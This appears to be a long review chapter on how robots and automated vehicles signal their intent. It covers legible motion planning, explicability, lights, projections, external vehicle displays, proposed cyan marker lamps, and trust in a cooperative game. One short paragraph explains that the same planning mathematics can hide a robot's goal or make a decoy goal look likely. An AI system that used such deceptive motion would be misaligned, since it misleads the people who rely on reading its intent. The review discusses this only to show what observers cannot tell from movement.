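The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each goal's value by the total for all the goals turns the values into probabilities. In effect, a goal is probable if going there through Q is nearly as efficient as going there directly.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part:

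Legibility = ∫ P(true goal, given the path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, the time remaining in a movement that lasts T seconds. Early moments count for more because almost any path makes the goal obvious by the end. The predictability score is exp(−C) for the complete path, so the path with the lowest C is always the most predictable.

An example with path length as the cost shows how the scores differ. A robot is going to A, but an observer thinks it is equally likely to be going to B. A and B are both 10 units from the start. The table compares a straight path with one that bends away from B, each at roughly the halfway point.

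| | Straight path to A | Exaggerated path to A |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered so far | 5 | 6 |
| Shortest remaining distance to A | 5 | 5.5 |
| Shortest remaining distance to B | 6 | 8 |
| Extra distance if the robot is going to A | 0 | 1.5 |
| Extra distance if the robot is going to B | 1 | 4 |
| Probability of A | 0.73 | 0.92 |

On the straight path, the formula gives exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 for B, so the probability of A is 1 ÷ 1.37, or about 0.73. On the exaggerated path, it gives exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22 for A and exp(−4) ≈ 0.02 for B, so the probability of A rises to about 0.92. The exaggerated path is a worse route to A, but it makes the observer more confident that the robot is heading to A because it is a much worse route to B.

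A rough legibility score can be calculated from three moments on each path. At the start, the observer gives the actual goal a probability of 0.5 on both paths. The halfway point has half the weight of the start, and the end has none. The score is about 0.58 for the straight path and 0.64 for the exaggerated one. But the exaggerated path is 11.5 units long instead of 10, so its predictability score is only about 22% of the straight path's.

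To generate legible motion, the planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This optimisation produces exaggerated movement, although nobody programmed exaggeration, a classic principle of animation, into the planner.

The amount of exaggeration depends on the scene. Goals that are close together require more exaggeration. To make the goal clear, the planner may steer closer to an obstacle than people would expect. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is a straight line, because veering to either side would suggest one of the outer goals.

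### Testing the scores on people

Dragan and Srinivasa describe an experiment with 432 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants watched videos of a character reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head the researchers had cropped out so that gaze couldn't reveal the target. The researchers used two paths for each character, one with a higher predictability score and one with a higher legibility score.

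To measure predictability, the researchers told participants the goal, asked them to imagine and draw the path, and then had them rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The path that the model scored as more predictable got ratings 0.8 points higher on average. The difference appeared for the dot and the human but not for HERB. (The p-value printed for the human, 0.28, would not normally count as significant and may be a misprint.)

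The researchers then asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that reaching straight ahead would knock over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

To measure legibility, the researchers asked other participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Faster correct answers scored more, and wrong answers scored zero. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. As the model predicted, people recognized the goal sooner from the legible paths, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute this small effect mainly to the cost function, since people disagree about what counts as efficient for a robot arm.

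Another weakness of the model is that a long detour doesn't lower the probability it assigns to the goal, because the distance already covered is the same for every goal and cancels out when the formula compares them. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two goals and the cost function they used, which penalises high speeds, the planner can always raise the score by exaggerating the motion further. They suspected that real observers would eventually decide that the robot was broken or going somewhere else, so they capped the cost of the path at β and called the paths within this limit a "trust region".

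To find a good limit, the researchers recruited 320 people, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Each person watched a dot follow one of seven paths, from a straight line to a very exaggerated curve with β set at 320. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall after that point, but it did not do so significantly. However, many people who saw the most exaggerated path either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing.

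In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a path. Their confidence, with wrong answers counted against them, was higher when β was 40 than when the path was straight or β was 320. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. A moderate bend helps, but finding the right amount requires tests with people, because the legibility score keeps rising past the point where people stop benefiting.

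### Legible motion in a shared task

Watching a video is easier than working beside a robot, so Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people prepare tea orders with one. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch ingredients from bins of the same colour. Each participant did the task with three kinds of motion:

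- Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything. It came from a planner that searches for a route by random sampling.
- Predictable motion took an efficient path straight to the cup.
- Legible motion exaggerated the reach to make the choice of cup clear.

The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups were close together and the participant did not know which one the robot would take. The researchers measured the time from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right colour or reached for the right ingredient. This coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion, but the comparison was biased against it because the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the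 least legible. When the cups were far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

The time saved did not clearly carry over to the whole task. Fifteen participants finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant. Videos showed that some people identified the cup early and then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. The nurse also loses some of the benefit of an early signal if she has to look twice before she steps aside.

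Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion overall, but their ratings of fluency, trust and safety did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion improved comfort, trust and perceived safety.

Most surprisingly, participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and their ratings of legibility and predictability had a correlation of 0.91. Some called the exaggerated reach "direct" or "efficient", although it was neither. Dragan and colleagues concluded that people rationalise whatever motion is easiest to work with as the motion they would have expected.

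To check this, the researchers showed videos to 16 other people who didn't have to guess the goal. About 70% of the time, this group said the efficient path was closer to what they expected. Questionnaires completed after a shared task may therefore not distinguish legibility from predictability, even when the robot's movements differ clearly in both. Asking people beforehand to draw or choose the path they expect avoids the problem.

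### Legibility, predictability and explicability

Planning researchers use "predictable" differently. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) reserve the word for behaviour that an observer can anticipate because there are few ways it could continue, and they call behaviour that matches expectations "explicable". The score exp(−C), which Dragan and colleagues call predictability, therefore measures what Chakraborti and colleagues call explicability. The table uses the later terms for the three properties and gives the formulas in words.

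| Property | What the observer knows beforehand | What the robot tries to maximise or minimise |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | A set of possible goals | Maximise the probability of the true goal, given the behaviour so far |
| Predictability | The goal | Maximise the probability of the rest of the plan, given the behaviour so far |
| Explicability | The goal | Minimise the distance between the behaviour and the nearest behaviour the observer expected |

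In simple cases, the probabilities reduce to counting. A legible plan minimizes the number of goals the observer could still believe in, and a predictable plan minimizes the number of ways it could be finished. An explicable plan is one the observer could have come up with.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that moves from cell to cell on a grid and cannot go backwards. Their first scene has three possible goals. One route is legible because its first step rules out two of them, while another leaves all three possible for several steps.

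In the second scene, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight there. The robot has an arm sticking out that might hit a wall, so it takes a longer route. The detour is inexplicable to an observer who doesn't know about the arm. But once the robot has started the detour, there is only one sensible way to finish, so the rest of the route is predictable.

The third scene has several equally short routes to a known goal. All are explicable, since the observer would accept any of them as a good plan. Only one is predictable after the first step, because the others still leave the robot more than one way to continue.

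The hospital robot's behaviour can also be explicable without being predictable. A nurse who knows it is going to the pharmacy may accept either of two corridors as reasonable without knowing which it will take, so she can't tell which side of the junction to stand on. The reverse happens if the robot takes an odd first turn that leaves only one way through. The turn will surprise her, but she will know where to stand.

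Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that people may need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks. Legible and predictable behaviour would still matter, since even someone who understands the robot perfectly may not know which of several deliveries it is making today.

Expectations are easier to model for movement than for whole tasks. Designers can usually assume that people expect a robot to take a short path, but they have no such simple rule for the order in which people expect it to make deliveries or clean rooms. Some researchers have tried to learn these expectations by asking people to label or score a robot's plans. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that averages from a crowd may not match any one person's expectations, and that participants may label plans by what they prefer instead of what they expect.

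Later researchers have broadened the term "legibility". *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) traces how the idea was extended from robot arm movements to plans made of separate actions. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) uses the word for how accurately people interpret a robot's explicit messages, so a flashing light can be "legible" when the robot is standing still.

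A planner can also use the mathematics to hide a robot's intent. It can obscure the true goal by keeping as many goals as possible plausible, or deceive the observer by making a decoy goal the most probable. The observer cannot tell from the movement alone whether the planner was designed to show the robot's intent or hide it. The swing to the left helps the nurse only because the hospital has chosen a robot that moves in ways that show its true goal.

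### When exaggeration looks like a malfunction

The trust region limits exaggeration but doesn't explain why people stop believing in either goal. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by adding an "unknown model" to the goals and abilities that the observer thinks the robot may have. Under the unknown model, every behaviour is equally likely. It represents the possibility that the robot has broken down or is doing something the observer hasn't considered. The observer initially gives it a low probability.

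This allows one calculation to produce all three measures:

- Explicability is the total probability of every model except the unknown one.
- Legibility is the total probability of the known models that have the robot's true goal.
- Predictability is the probability of the robot's actual next steps, averaged over all the models.

Every model that counts towards legibility also counts towards explicability, so legibility cannot be high when explicability is low. A robot that behaves too strangely therefore stops communicating its goal.

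In the earlier example with goals A and B, suppose the unknown model has a fixed weight of 0.05, on a scale where a perfectly efficient path to A has a weight of 1. The table adds a third path that swings much wider. After 10 units, this path has 5 left to reach A and would need 9 to reach B.

| Path to A | Total length | Probability of A with only two goals | Probability of A with the unknown model | Probability of the unknown model |
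|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| Exaggerated | 11.5 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Very exaggerated | 15 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The longest path looks the most legible without the unknown model. When that model is included, moderate exaggeration still helps a little, but the longest path mostly makes the observer think something is wrong. The weight of 0.05 is arbitrary, and a nurse who has seen the robot break down twice this week would presumably start with a higher weight.

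Sreedharan and colleagues tested the account in three small online studies using maps showing an office robot. In the third, which is the most relevant to exaggeration, participants saw the beginning of a route and had to say whether the robot was going for coffee, mail or neither. The robot couldn't move backwards, so once it had gone far enough to one side it could no longer reach the mail. A standard legibility score would treat that as strong evidence for coffee. But 27 of the 30 people who saw a roundabout route answered "neither", while 28 of the 31 who saw a more direct route correctly chose coffee.

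This is a large difference, but the study made it easy to answer "neither". Participants read that the robot might have other tasks, and the maps included a plant and a rubbish bin that were not in the instructions. Some participants may have thought that the robot was going to empty the bin, which is a sensible goal and not a malfunction. But real hospitals and offices are full of such objects, so the result still gives designers a reason not to assume that people will consider only a short list of goals.

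The first study tested whether surprise depends on the alternatives a robot passes up. Twenty-two people rated how surprising the same kind of detour was on two maps, one of which had more routes close to the expected one. They rated the detour slightly more surprising on that map (8.2 versus 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10). The difference was in the predicted direction but only just significant (p = 0.04).

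The second study tested whether behaviour is as explicable when it fits two possible goals as when it fits one. The 63 usable answers showed no significant difference in surprise. This is compatible with the account, but a study of that size could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Where the observer is looking

The standard formula assumes that the observer can see the whole movement from above or in front. A person sitting beside a robot arm can barely see it bend to the right. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, therefore projected the path onto a flat picture of what the observer sees and calculated the cost in that picture. From the side, the more distant of two bottles appears higher, so the planner made the arm exaggerate its movement upwards instead of to the right.

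Changing the path of a simulated robot arm roughly doubled the share of people who identified its goal, from 20% to 44%. But if participants had only two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's opening example, even the higher figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's path may not be enough for some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

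The planner also handles cases where something hides part of the robot's path. Bending the path doesn't help an observer who can't see the robot, so the planner keeps the hidden part straight and exaggerates the visible part. In a test with 94 usable answers, people understood the robot's intent better when its path passed a small "window" in the hidden area than when the path was planned without accounting for the obstruction.

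A robot moving among many people cannot choose a path that suits all of them. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni (2022) showed 300 people videos of a robot waiter from five seats around a restaurant table. The researchers gave more weight to the parts of the robot's path that a particular diner could see. With this change, the diner with the worst view could see the robot for 43% of its trip to the table, up from 25%.

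The adapted paths helped people with a poor view be sure of the robot's destination for longer before it arrived. People with a full view gained little or nothing, and paths designed for one diner were often less clear to others. Some paths also made people change their minds more often, apparently because the robot turned sharply after coming into view.

The participants' comments suggest a problem with the model. More than half said they had judged the destination by the robot's direction of movement, and many had looked at its eyes. The formula is based on how far the robot still has to go, so a small shift to one side of the midline between two tables can greatly change the calculated probability, even if the diners hardly notice the shift. Taylor and colleagues propose a version based on heading instead.

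Attention matters as well as eyesight. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) represents distraction by dividing all the costs by a number, λ, that grows as a person pays less attention. The example with goals A and B effectively used a λ of 1. With a λ of 5, the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.55 on the straight path and from 0.92 to 0.62 on the exaggerated one. A very distracted person would be close to guessing in both cases.

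### Which intent to show

Goyal and colleagues also question whether a robot's destination is what it should make clear. In a corridor, a robot going to the far end is not going to the near end, so the most efficient path is also the most legible. But a pedestrian coming the other way still doesn't know which side the robot will pass on. The nurse at the junction has a similar need, since she can step aside safely without knowing about the pharmacy.

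In one study, 45 people walked up and down a hallway, putting stickers on boards at each end, while a robot travelled in the opposite direction. People moved more smoothly when the robot's motion signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, especially if the robot updated its choice of side as they approached. They also rated this robot as more competent and less demanding to deal with. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted pedestrians move smoothly, but their ratings did not consistently reflect the benefit.

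In another recent extension, a robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred for someone else. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks at robot arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick. The arm infers the user's goal and helps them reach it, but an efficient movement towards a tissue may look just like a movement towards the cup beside it. Users then keep steering because they can't tell whether the arm has inferred the right goal.

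At each moment, the planner compares how likely a movement would be if the user wanted the tissue with how likely it would be if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. It favours movements that distinguish the two goals, but weighs this against progress towards the target. The arm also takes more control as its estimate of the user's goal becomes more certain and as it nears the target, so users can sense how certain the estimate is from how strongly the arm helps. In studies with 20 people using a simulation and 15 using a real arm, users understood the arm's estimate better and put less effort into controlling it than with ordinary assistance.

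Planners are also becoming better able to vary how much they exaggerate a robot's movement. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a learned system that can produce anything from ambiguous to highly legible paths. Tests so far cover only simulated reaching tasks without human participants, so it is still unknown where on that range people find the motion clearest. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends testing such methods with hidden areas, delays and ambiguous goals, and in repeated studies with people. Most experiments on legible motion involve a single short session.

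### What movement leaves out about reasons

An observer who infers a robot's goal from its path has to assume that she knows the rest of its situation. In the formula, the costs are fixed and only the goal is unknown. Suppose the nurse thinks the main corridor is clear and knows it is the quickest way to the pharmacy. When the robot swings left, she will tend to conclude that it is going somewhere else. The swing makes the turn clear, but it misleads her about the destination because she doesn't know why the robot is turning.

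Movement can reveal some of a robot's beliefs. The joystick-controlled arm shows its estimate of what the user wants, but that estimate is also its current goal, so the arm is still showing intent. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) mentions research on robots that use motion to show that they can't complete a task. Sreedharan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the definition of legibility from goals to any part of a robot's model, which would include its map. For example, the hospital robot could suggest that the main corridor is blocked by rolling up to it, stopping and turning away.

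This works only if the observer is already considering the right explanation and the other explanations would lead to different movements. A robot that avoids the main corridor during visiting hours might stop and turn in the same way as one whose map shows an obstruction. It is hard to think of a movement that would show the nurse when the robot last updated its map. The robot on the grid cannot use a detour to show that its arm might hit the wall. It would have to communicate that fact another way, which planning researchers call model reconciliation.

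People often supply a reason when a robot's movement doesn't make its reason clear. In the tea experiment, the robot with functional motion followed a randomly sampled path that the researchers had chosen because it was hard to read. Participants thought the robot was "searching before selecting a cup" or had "tricked" them.

Exaggeration may even encourage false beliefs about reasons, because part of the path's shape is there only for the observer's benefit. Of the five people who described how HERB would reach for an object, two expected it to come from the side because of the other object, and one of these two thought its hand might knock that object over. People who think this way could easily believe that an exaggerated reach is meant to avoid something. A nurse who sees the hospital robot swing wide before a turn may correctly infer that it is going left, but wrongly think it is avoiding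 a spill on the floor.

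## Announcing intent with lights, projections, displays and speech

The robot could show the nurse the same left turn with an arrow of light, and then take the shortest path through the junction instead of swinging wide. But she has to know what the arrow means, and the robot's designers have to decide what to announce, how early, to whom and through which channel.

### From a plan to a signal

The robot's plan may be a list of several hundred positions, each with a time and a speed, ending at the pharmacy door. People in the corridor couldn't use all of that, so the software extracts part of it. A single arrow can show the next move ("left"). The path over the next few metres needs a picture, and the goal needs a word or symbol that people recognise.

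The information worth showing depends on the audience. Pascher and colleagues distinguish collaborators, observers, coworkers and bystanders, in descending order of involvement with the robot. A visitor in the corridor is a bystander and needs to know only the robot's next move. A pharmacist waiting to load the robot would rather know its goal and arrival time, and a technician supervising six robots from an office may want to see every path on a map.

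How early a signal must start depends on the robot's speed, the length of the message and the time a person needs to respond. Suppose the robot travels at one metre per second, and the nurse needs four seconds to notice an arrow, understand it and step aside with her tray. The arrow must light up at least four metres before the junction. Saying "I am going left to the pharmacy" takes about two seconds, so the speaker should start about six metres before the junction.

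Announcing the turn much earlier causes other problems. At 20 metres, there may be another side corridor before the turn, in which case the nurse can't tell which left the robot means. The plan is also more likely to change before the robot gets there. If there is a 5% chance each second that the robot will replan, an announcement made four seconds ahead stays true 81% of the time, and one made 20 seconds ahead only 36%. Li and colleagues warn designers about premature or stale messages.

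The channel largely determines who receives the message. Li and colleagues cite Debargha Dey's classification of vehicle displays, which separates signals for one receiver, several chosen receivers and everyone in range. A vibrating wristband reaches one person, while a lamp or loudspeaker reaches anyone nearby.

Lights and displays can indicate an exact place, but people overlook them in cluttered surroundings. Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it can irritate them and doesn't work in loud places. Vibration works in noise but can't convey much information. Li and colleagues suggest combining channels, with a conspicuous cue first and the detail afterwards. They also advise designers to check whether incidental cues, such as motor noise, contradict the intended message.

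### Tested signals in five channels

A projector can draw the robot's path on the floor, so people don't have to work out where an arrow leads. In *That's on my mind!*, Chadalavada, Andreasson and colleagues (2015) put a projector on a robotic forklift and had people encounter it in realistic situations. Even simple information, such as the forklift's trajectory and the floor space it was about to occupy, improved how people responded to it. The method needs clear floor space and fairly dim light, so it may not work in a crowded, brightly lit place such as a hospital corridor at visiting time.

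Augmented reality suits robot arms because it can draw a path in mid-air. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), Rosen, Whitney and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether an arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. With a headset that overlaid the planned movement on the real scene, people were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than with the next best method. But everyone who needs to see the planned movement has to wear a headset, so the method is more practical for a factory worker than for a hospital visitor.

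Lights are cheaper, and viewers need no equipment to see them. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015), in *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, tested four light patterns on drones, one of them modelled on a car's indicator. Viewers had to predict where the drone would fly. Three of the four patterns made them faster and more accurate than no signal, so a pattern can't be assumed to help without testing.

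The test of vibration closest to the nurse's situation is in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2020) by Che, Okamura and Sadigh. A mobile robot crossed paths at right angles with a person wearing a vibrating device. The robot's planner predicted how the person would react to the robot's movements and to a vibration, and chose both accordingly. People found this robot easier to understand, needed less effort and trusted it more than a robot that only avoided collisions. Because the planner also changed the robot's movements, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the vibration.

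In *How Robot Verbal Feedback Can Improve Team Performance in Human-Robot Task Collaborations*, St. Clair and Matarić (2015) found that a robot's short spoken remarks during a shared task improved both the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot. The robot announced its own next action but also suggested what its partner should do, so the announcements may account for only part of the gain.

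We can't use these experiments to rank the five channels, because each used a different task and mostly compared a signal with no signal. They also measured different parts of the plan. For example, judging whether an arm will hit a block requires knowing its whole path, which a ring of lights can't show.

### External displays on automated vehicles

Pedestrians often settle who goes first by looking at the driver. The German motoring association ADAC (2025) lists places where road users commonly rely on such non-verbal signals, including busy right turns, narrow stretches of road and junctions with pedestrians and cyclists. In an automated car, the person behind the windscreen is a passenger, and a wave from them does not affect what the car does.

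Researchers have therefore proposed external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which are lights, screens or projections aimed at people outside the vehicle. According to *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), they help pedestrians recognise that a car is yielding, particularly when it is moving slowly or its intent is hard to see. That makes sense, because a car creeping towards a crossing at walking pace doesn't show its intent through its movement the way a car braking firmly 30 metres away does.

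An eHMI can show the car's state, its intention or an instruction to the pedestrian. These messages differ in how much information the car needs to get them right and in how much the pedestrian still has to check.

| Kind of message | Example | What the car must know | What the pedestrian must still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | "Automated mode" | Which system is driving | Whether this car will stop, and all other traffic |
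| Intention | "I am yielding" | Its own plan | All other traffic |
| Instruction | "Cross now" | Its own plan and whether the whole road is safe | Nothing, if the pedestrian takes it literally |

An instruction to cross reveals the car's intent only indirectly. The pedestrian infers that the car will wait, because inviting someone across would otherwise be dangerous.

Recent studies use different codes for these messages. In *eHMI for All* (2026), a virtual-reality study with pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, a strip of LEDs blinks as soon as the car intends to let the participant cross. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), a strip instructs pedestrians to cross when it is green and to wait when it is red. That study also includes a pair of animated eyes on the car, which look towards the pedestrian to signal that the car has noticed them and that it is safe to cross. The eyes therefore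 convey a belief and imply an intention.

A pedestrian who meets all of these on one street would have to learn each code separately. Unlike pedestrians on a real street, the participants in *eHMI for All* read beforehand what the blinking meant. Colour is also ambiguous. Green could mean "you may go", as on a pedestrian signal, or "I am going", and a pedestrian should cross in the first case but wait in the second.

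Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021) tested this ambiguity in *External Human–Machine Interfaces*. They showed 103 people pictures of cars with text displays and asked whether they would cross. Some displays instructed the pedestrian ("WALK", "DON'T WALK"), some described the car ("BRAKING", "DRIVING") and some could be read either way ("GO", "STOP"). People rated the instructions as clearer, agreed more closely on how to respond to them, and responded to them faster than to "BRAKING" or "STOP". When the text was ambiguous, most people took it as addressed to them and said they would cross for "GO" and stay put for "STOP".

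So instructions are the clearest messages, but eHMI researchers mostly advise against them, more because of safety than comprehension. A car can reliably signal its own plan, but it can't guarantee that a motorcyclist isn't about to overtake it. Showing people a picture on a screen doesn't test for this danger, since they can't get hurt by following the instruction. "BRAKING" takes longer to interpret partly because it leaves the decision to the pedestrian, who has to check the rest of the road anyway.

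Pedestrians themselves like external displays. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) asked people to compare a fully automated car with and without one:

| With the display | More | About the same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 79.74% | 5.23% | 15.03% |
| Trusted the car | 75.16% | 5.23% | 19.61% |
| Found its intent easy to understand | 84.31% | 3.27% | 12.42% |

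The share who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.50%, or from one person to 13 out of 153. Crossing immediately saves them time if the car is yielding but puts them at risk if it isn't. These are survey answers, and people may behave more cautiously at a real kerb, or less cautiously after a year of displays that were always right.

### Wrong recipients and changed plans

A light on the front of a car is visible to everyone ahead of it, including people the message doesn't apply to. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) used eye-tracking to study this on a virtual street with several lanes. When a car in one lane signalled that it was yielding, some pedestrians relied on that signal when dealing with a car in another lane. For signals from the first lane, the type of display significantly affected how many people were misled.

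The problem eased when the car in the other lane also had a display, and the study suggests that pedestrians then relied less on the first car's message. For the next couple of decades, though, many automated cars will share the road with human-driven cars that have no display. This will expose pedestrians to the more dangerous situation, in which one car signals that it is yielding and the other signals nothing.

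Careful wording can reduce the harm when the wrong pedestrian reads a car's message. "I am yielding" is still true for that person, though they may draw a false conclusion about the next lane, whereas "Cross now" is wrong for anyone standing in front of a different car. A message to a person's phone would reach the right individual more reliably, but only if that person carries one and the car can identify which phone is theirs.

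Plans that change after the car announces them are harder to deal with, because the message was correct at the time. A car may signal that it is yielding and then lose sight of the pedestrian behind a parked van. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) created a similar situation in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator. When the car yielded, its display sometimes came on. For half the participants, this happened one second before the car began to slow down, and for the others, one second after.

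People trusted the car more with the display than without it, and those who saw it early also crossed earlier. In two of the 50 trials the display came on but the car kept going. The first time this happened, 35% of participants walked into the road, where they could have been hit on a real street. Afterwards their trust fell and their sense of risk rose sharply.

In those trials, the group that got the early signal was not significantly more likely to walk out, so delaying the signal by two seconds didn't solve the problem. Still, there is a good case for announcing a manoeuvre only once the car has committed to it, for example when it is already braking, because the pedestrian can then check the message against the movement. If the plan changes, the safest response is usually to stop first and update the display afterwards. The same goes for the hospital robot. By the time a bed rolls into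 the side corridor, the nurse has already stepped right because of the first announcement, and switching off the arrow won't tell her where to go next.

### Rules for vehicle lights

Regulators in 2026 are concentrating on the simplest message, the vehicle's current state. Carter (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, announced proposed changes to the federal lighting standard on 23 October. The changes would let manufacturers fit cyan marker lamps that come on only when the automated system is driving and nobody has to watch the road.

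Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* describes a draft rule that would allow a car to have four to eight of these lamps, spread over the front, sides and rear. They would have to shine steadily and all switch on and off together. The lamps would be optional, so the absence of cyan would not prove that a human is driving. The public has 30 days to comment on the draft after its official publication.

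The United Nations is making a parallel effort. Its working party on vehicle lighting met from 20 to 23 October, according to the UN's *Session Program* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents, reports that a task force presented the first draft of an international regulation on marker lamps at the meeting. Japan wanted to finalise the draft without delay, but the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about the turquoise colour.

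One proposal from September, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would turn off the marker lamp on whichever side the direction indicator is flashing. Giving the signal of intent priority over the signal of state is sensible, because a cyclist beside the car needs to know about the turn more urgently than whether the car is driving itself.

Carmakers are less keen on such lamps, and their international association, OICA, argued in an April position paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) that nobody has shown a net safety benefit in real traffic. It also warned that the lamps could make automated vehicles targets for violence or cargo theft, and that people could fake the signal. Supporters want the lamps partly for other reasons, including social acceptance, traffic enforcement and easier passage for emergency vehicles.

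A steady cyan lamp shows a pedestrian at the kerb that there's no point in seeking eye contact, but not whether the car will stop. People might even think the lamp means the car has detected them, or assume that an automated car always gives way. ADAC expects automated vehicles to drive very defensively, and a pedestrian who expects the same could treat the lamp as an invitation to cross.

### Sharing intentions in a cooperative game

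The displays above are mostly for people who want to stay out of a machine's way, but Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, studied people who have to work with one. Sixty people recruited online played a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The participant controlled one cook and a simple planning algorithm the other. Together they had 50 seconds to fetch onions and tomatoes, cook soups and serve as many as possible.

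Half the participants saw only the kitchen, while the other half also saw the agent's intentions at three levels drawn from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's theory. Distal intentions concern the overall goal, proximal intentions the action at hand, and motor intentions the movement itself. In a kitchen, these would roughly be the recipe, the next ingredient and the next few steps. Everyone played three practice games and then five blocks of ten rounds. The researchers rotated or mirrored the layouts between blocks so that people couldn't just memorise them. After the last block, participants rated 23 statements about the agent on a five-point scale.

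| Measure | Group that saw intentions, compared with the other group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | Higher | 0.028 |
| Agent's perceived contribution to the team | Higher | 0.019 |
| Perceived fluency of the teamwork | Higher, but not significantly | 0.056 |
| Quality of the working alliance | No significant difference | Not given |
| Number of key presses | Fewer | 0.046 |
| Team score | No significant difference | 0.370 |

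Both groups improved with practice. The researchers had expected the group that saw intentions to score higher as well, and it did not.

The effect on trust is modest. The test statistic suggests that a randomly chosen participant who had seen the agent's intentions would report more trust than one who had not about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the display made no difference. The published p-values for the questionnaire also appear to come from one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.04 for the agent's contribution and 0.06 for trust. The prediction was reasonable, but the result needs replication before anyone relies heavily on it.

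Participants who saw the agent's intentions pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as putting an onion in the pot. Le Guillou and colleagues take this as a sign that participants adapted to the agent's plans and wasted fewer moves. Getting the same score with less effort is useful, particularly for someone with a hand occupied, such as a nurse carrying a tray.

The agent was equally competent in both groups, so the extra trust came from the display. Participants who saw the agent's intentions also credited it with more of the work, and the difference in perceived contribution was larger than the difference in what it did. Across the study, scores were lower where people gave the agent more credit and higher where they pressed more keys themselves, so leaving more of the cooking to the agent probably did not improve scores. A clear display on an unreliable machine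 could therefore lead people to intervene less when they should intervene more.

It is also possible that the other group trusted the agent too little, and that the display brought trust closer to the right level. The study can't distinguish these cases because it didn't measure how much trust the agent deserved. The researchers asked about trust only once, at the end, and never made the agent better or worse. An experiment on calibration would vary the agent's reliability and check whether people relied on it less when it made mistakes. The paper's subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance", also goes further than its evidence because the researchers didn't vary performance.

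The study also cannot show whether reasons would have worked better. Le Guillou and colleagues call their display "intention-based explanations", but it showed participants the agent's goals and next moves, and the only comparison condition gave them no information. Perhaps people trust any partner that keeps them informed. A fairer test would add a group that sees reasons, such as "the pot still needs an onion", and another that sees both intentions and reasons.

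The researchers say they don't consider reasons useless. Their argument for intentions is partly practical. If an agent was trained by deep reinforcement learning, extracting its goal may be easier than explaining which features of the kitchen made it step to the right.

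## Explaining the reasons for an action

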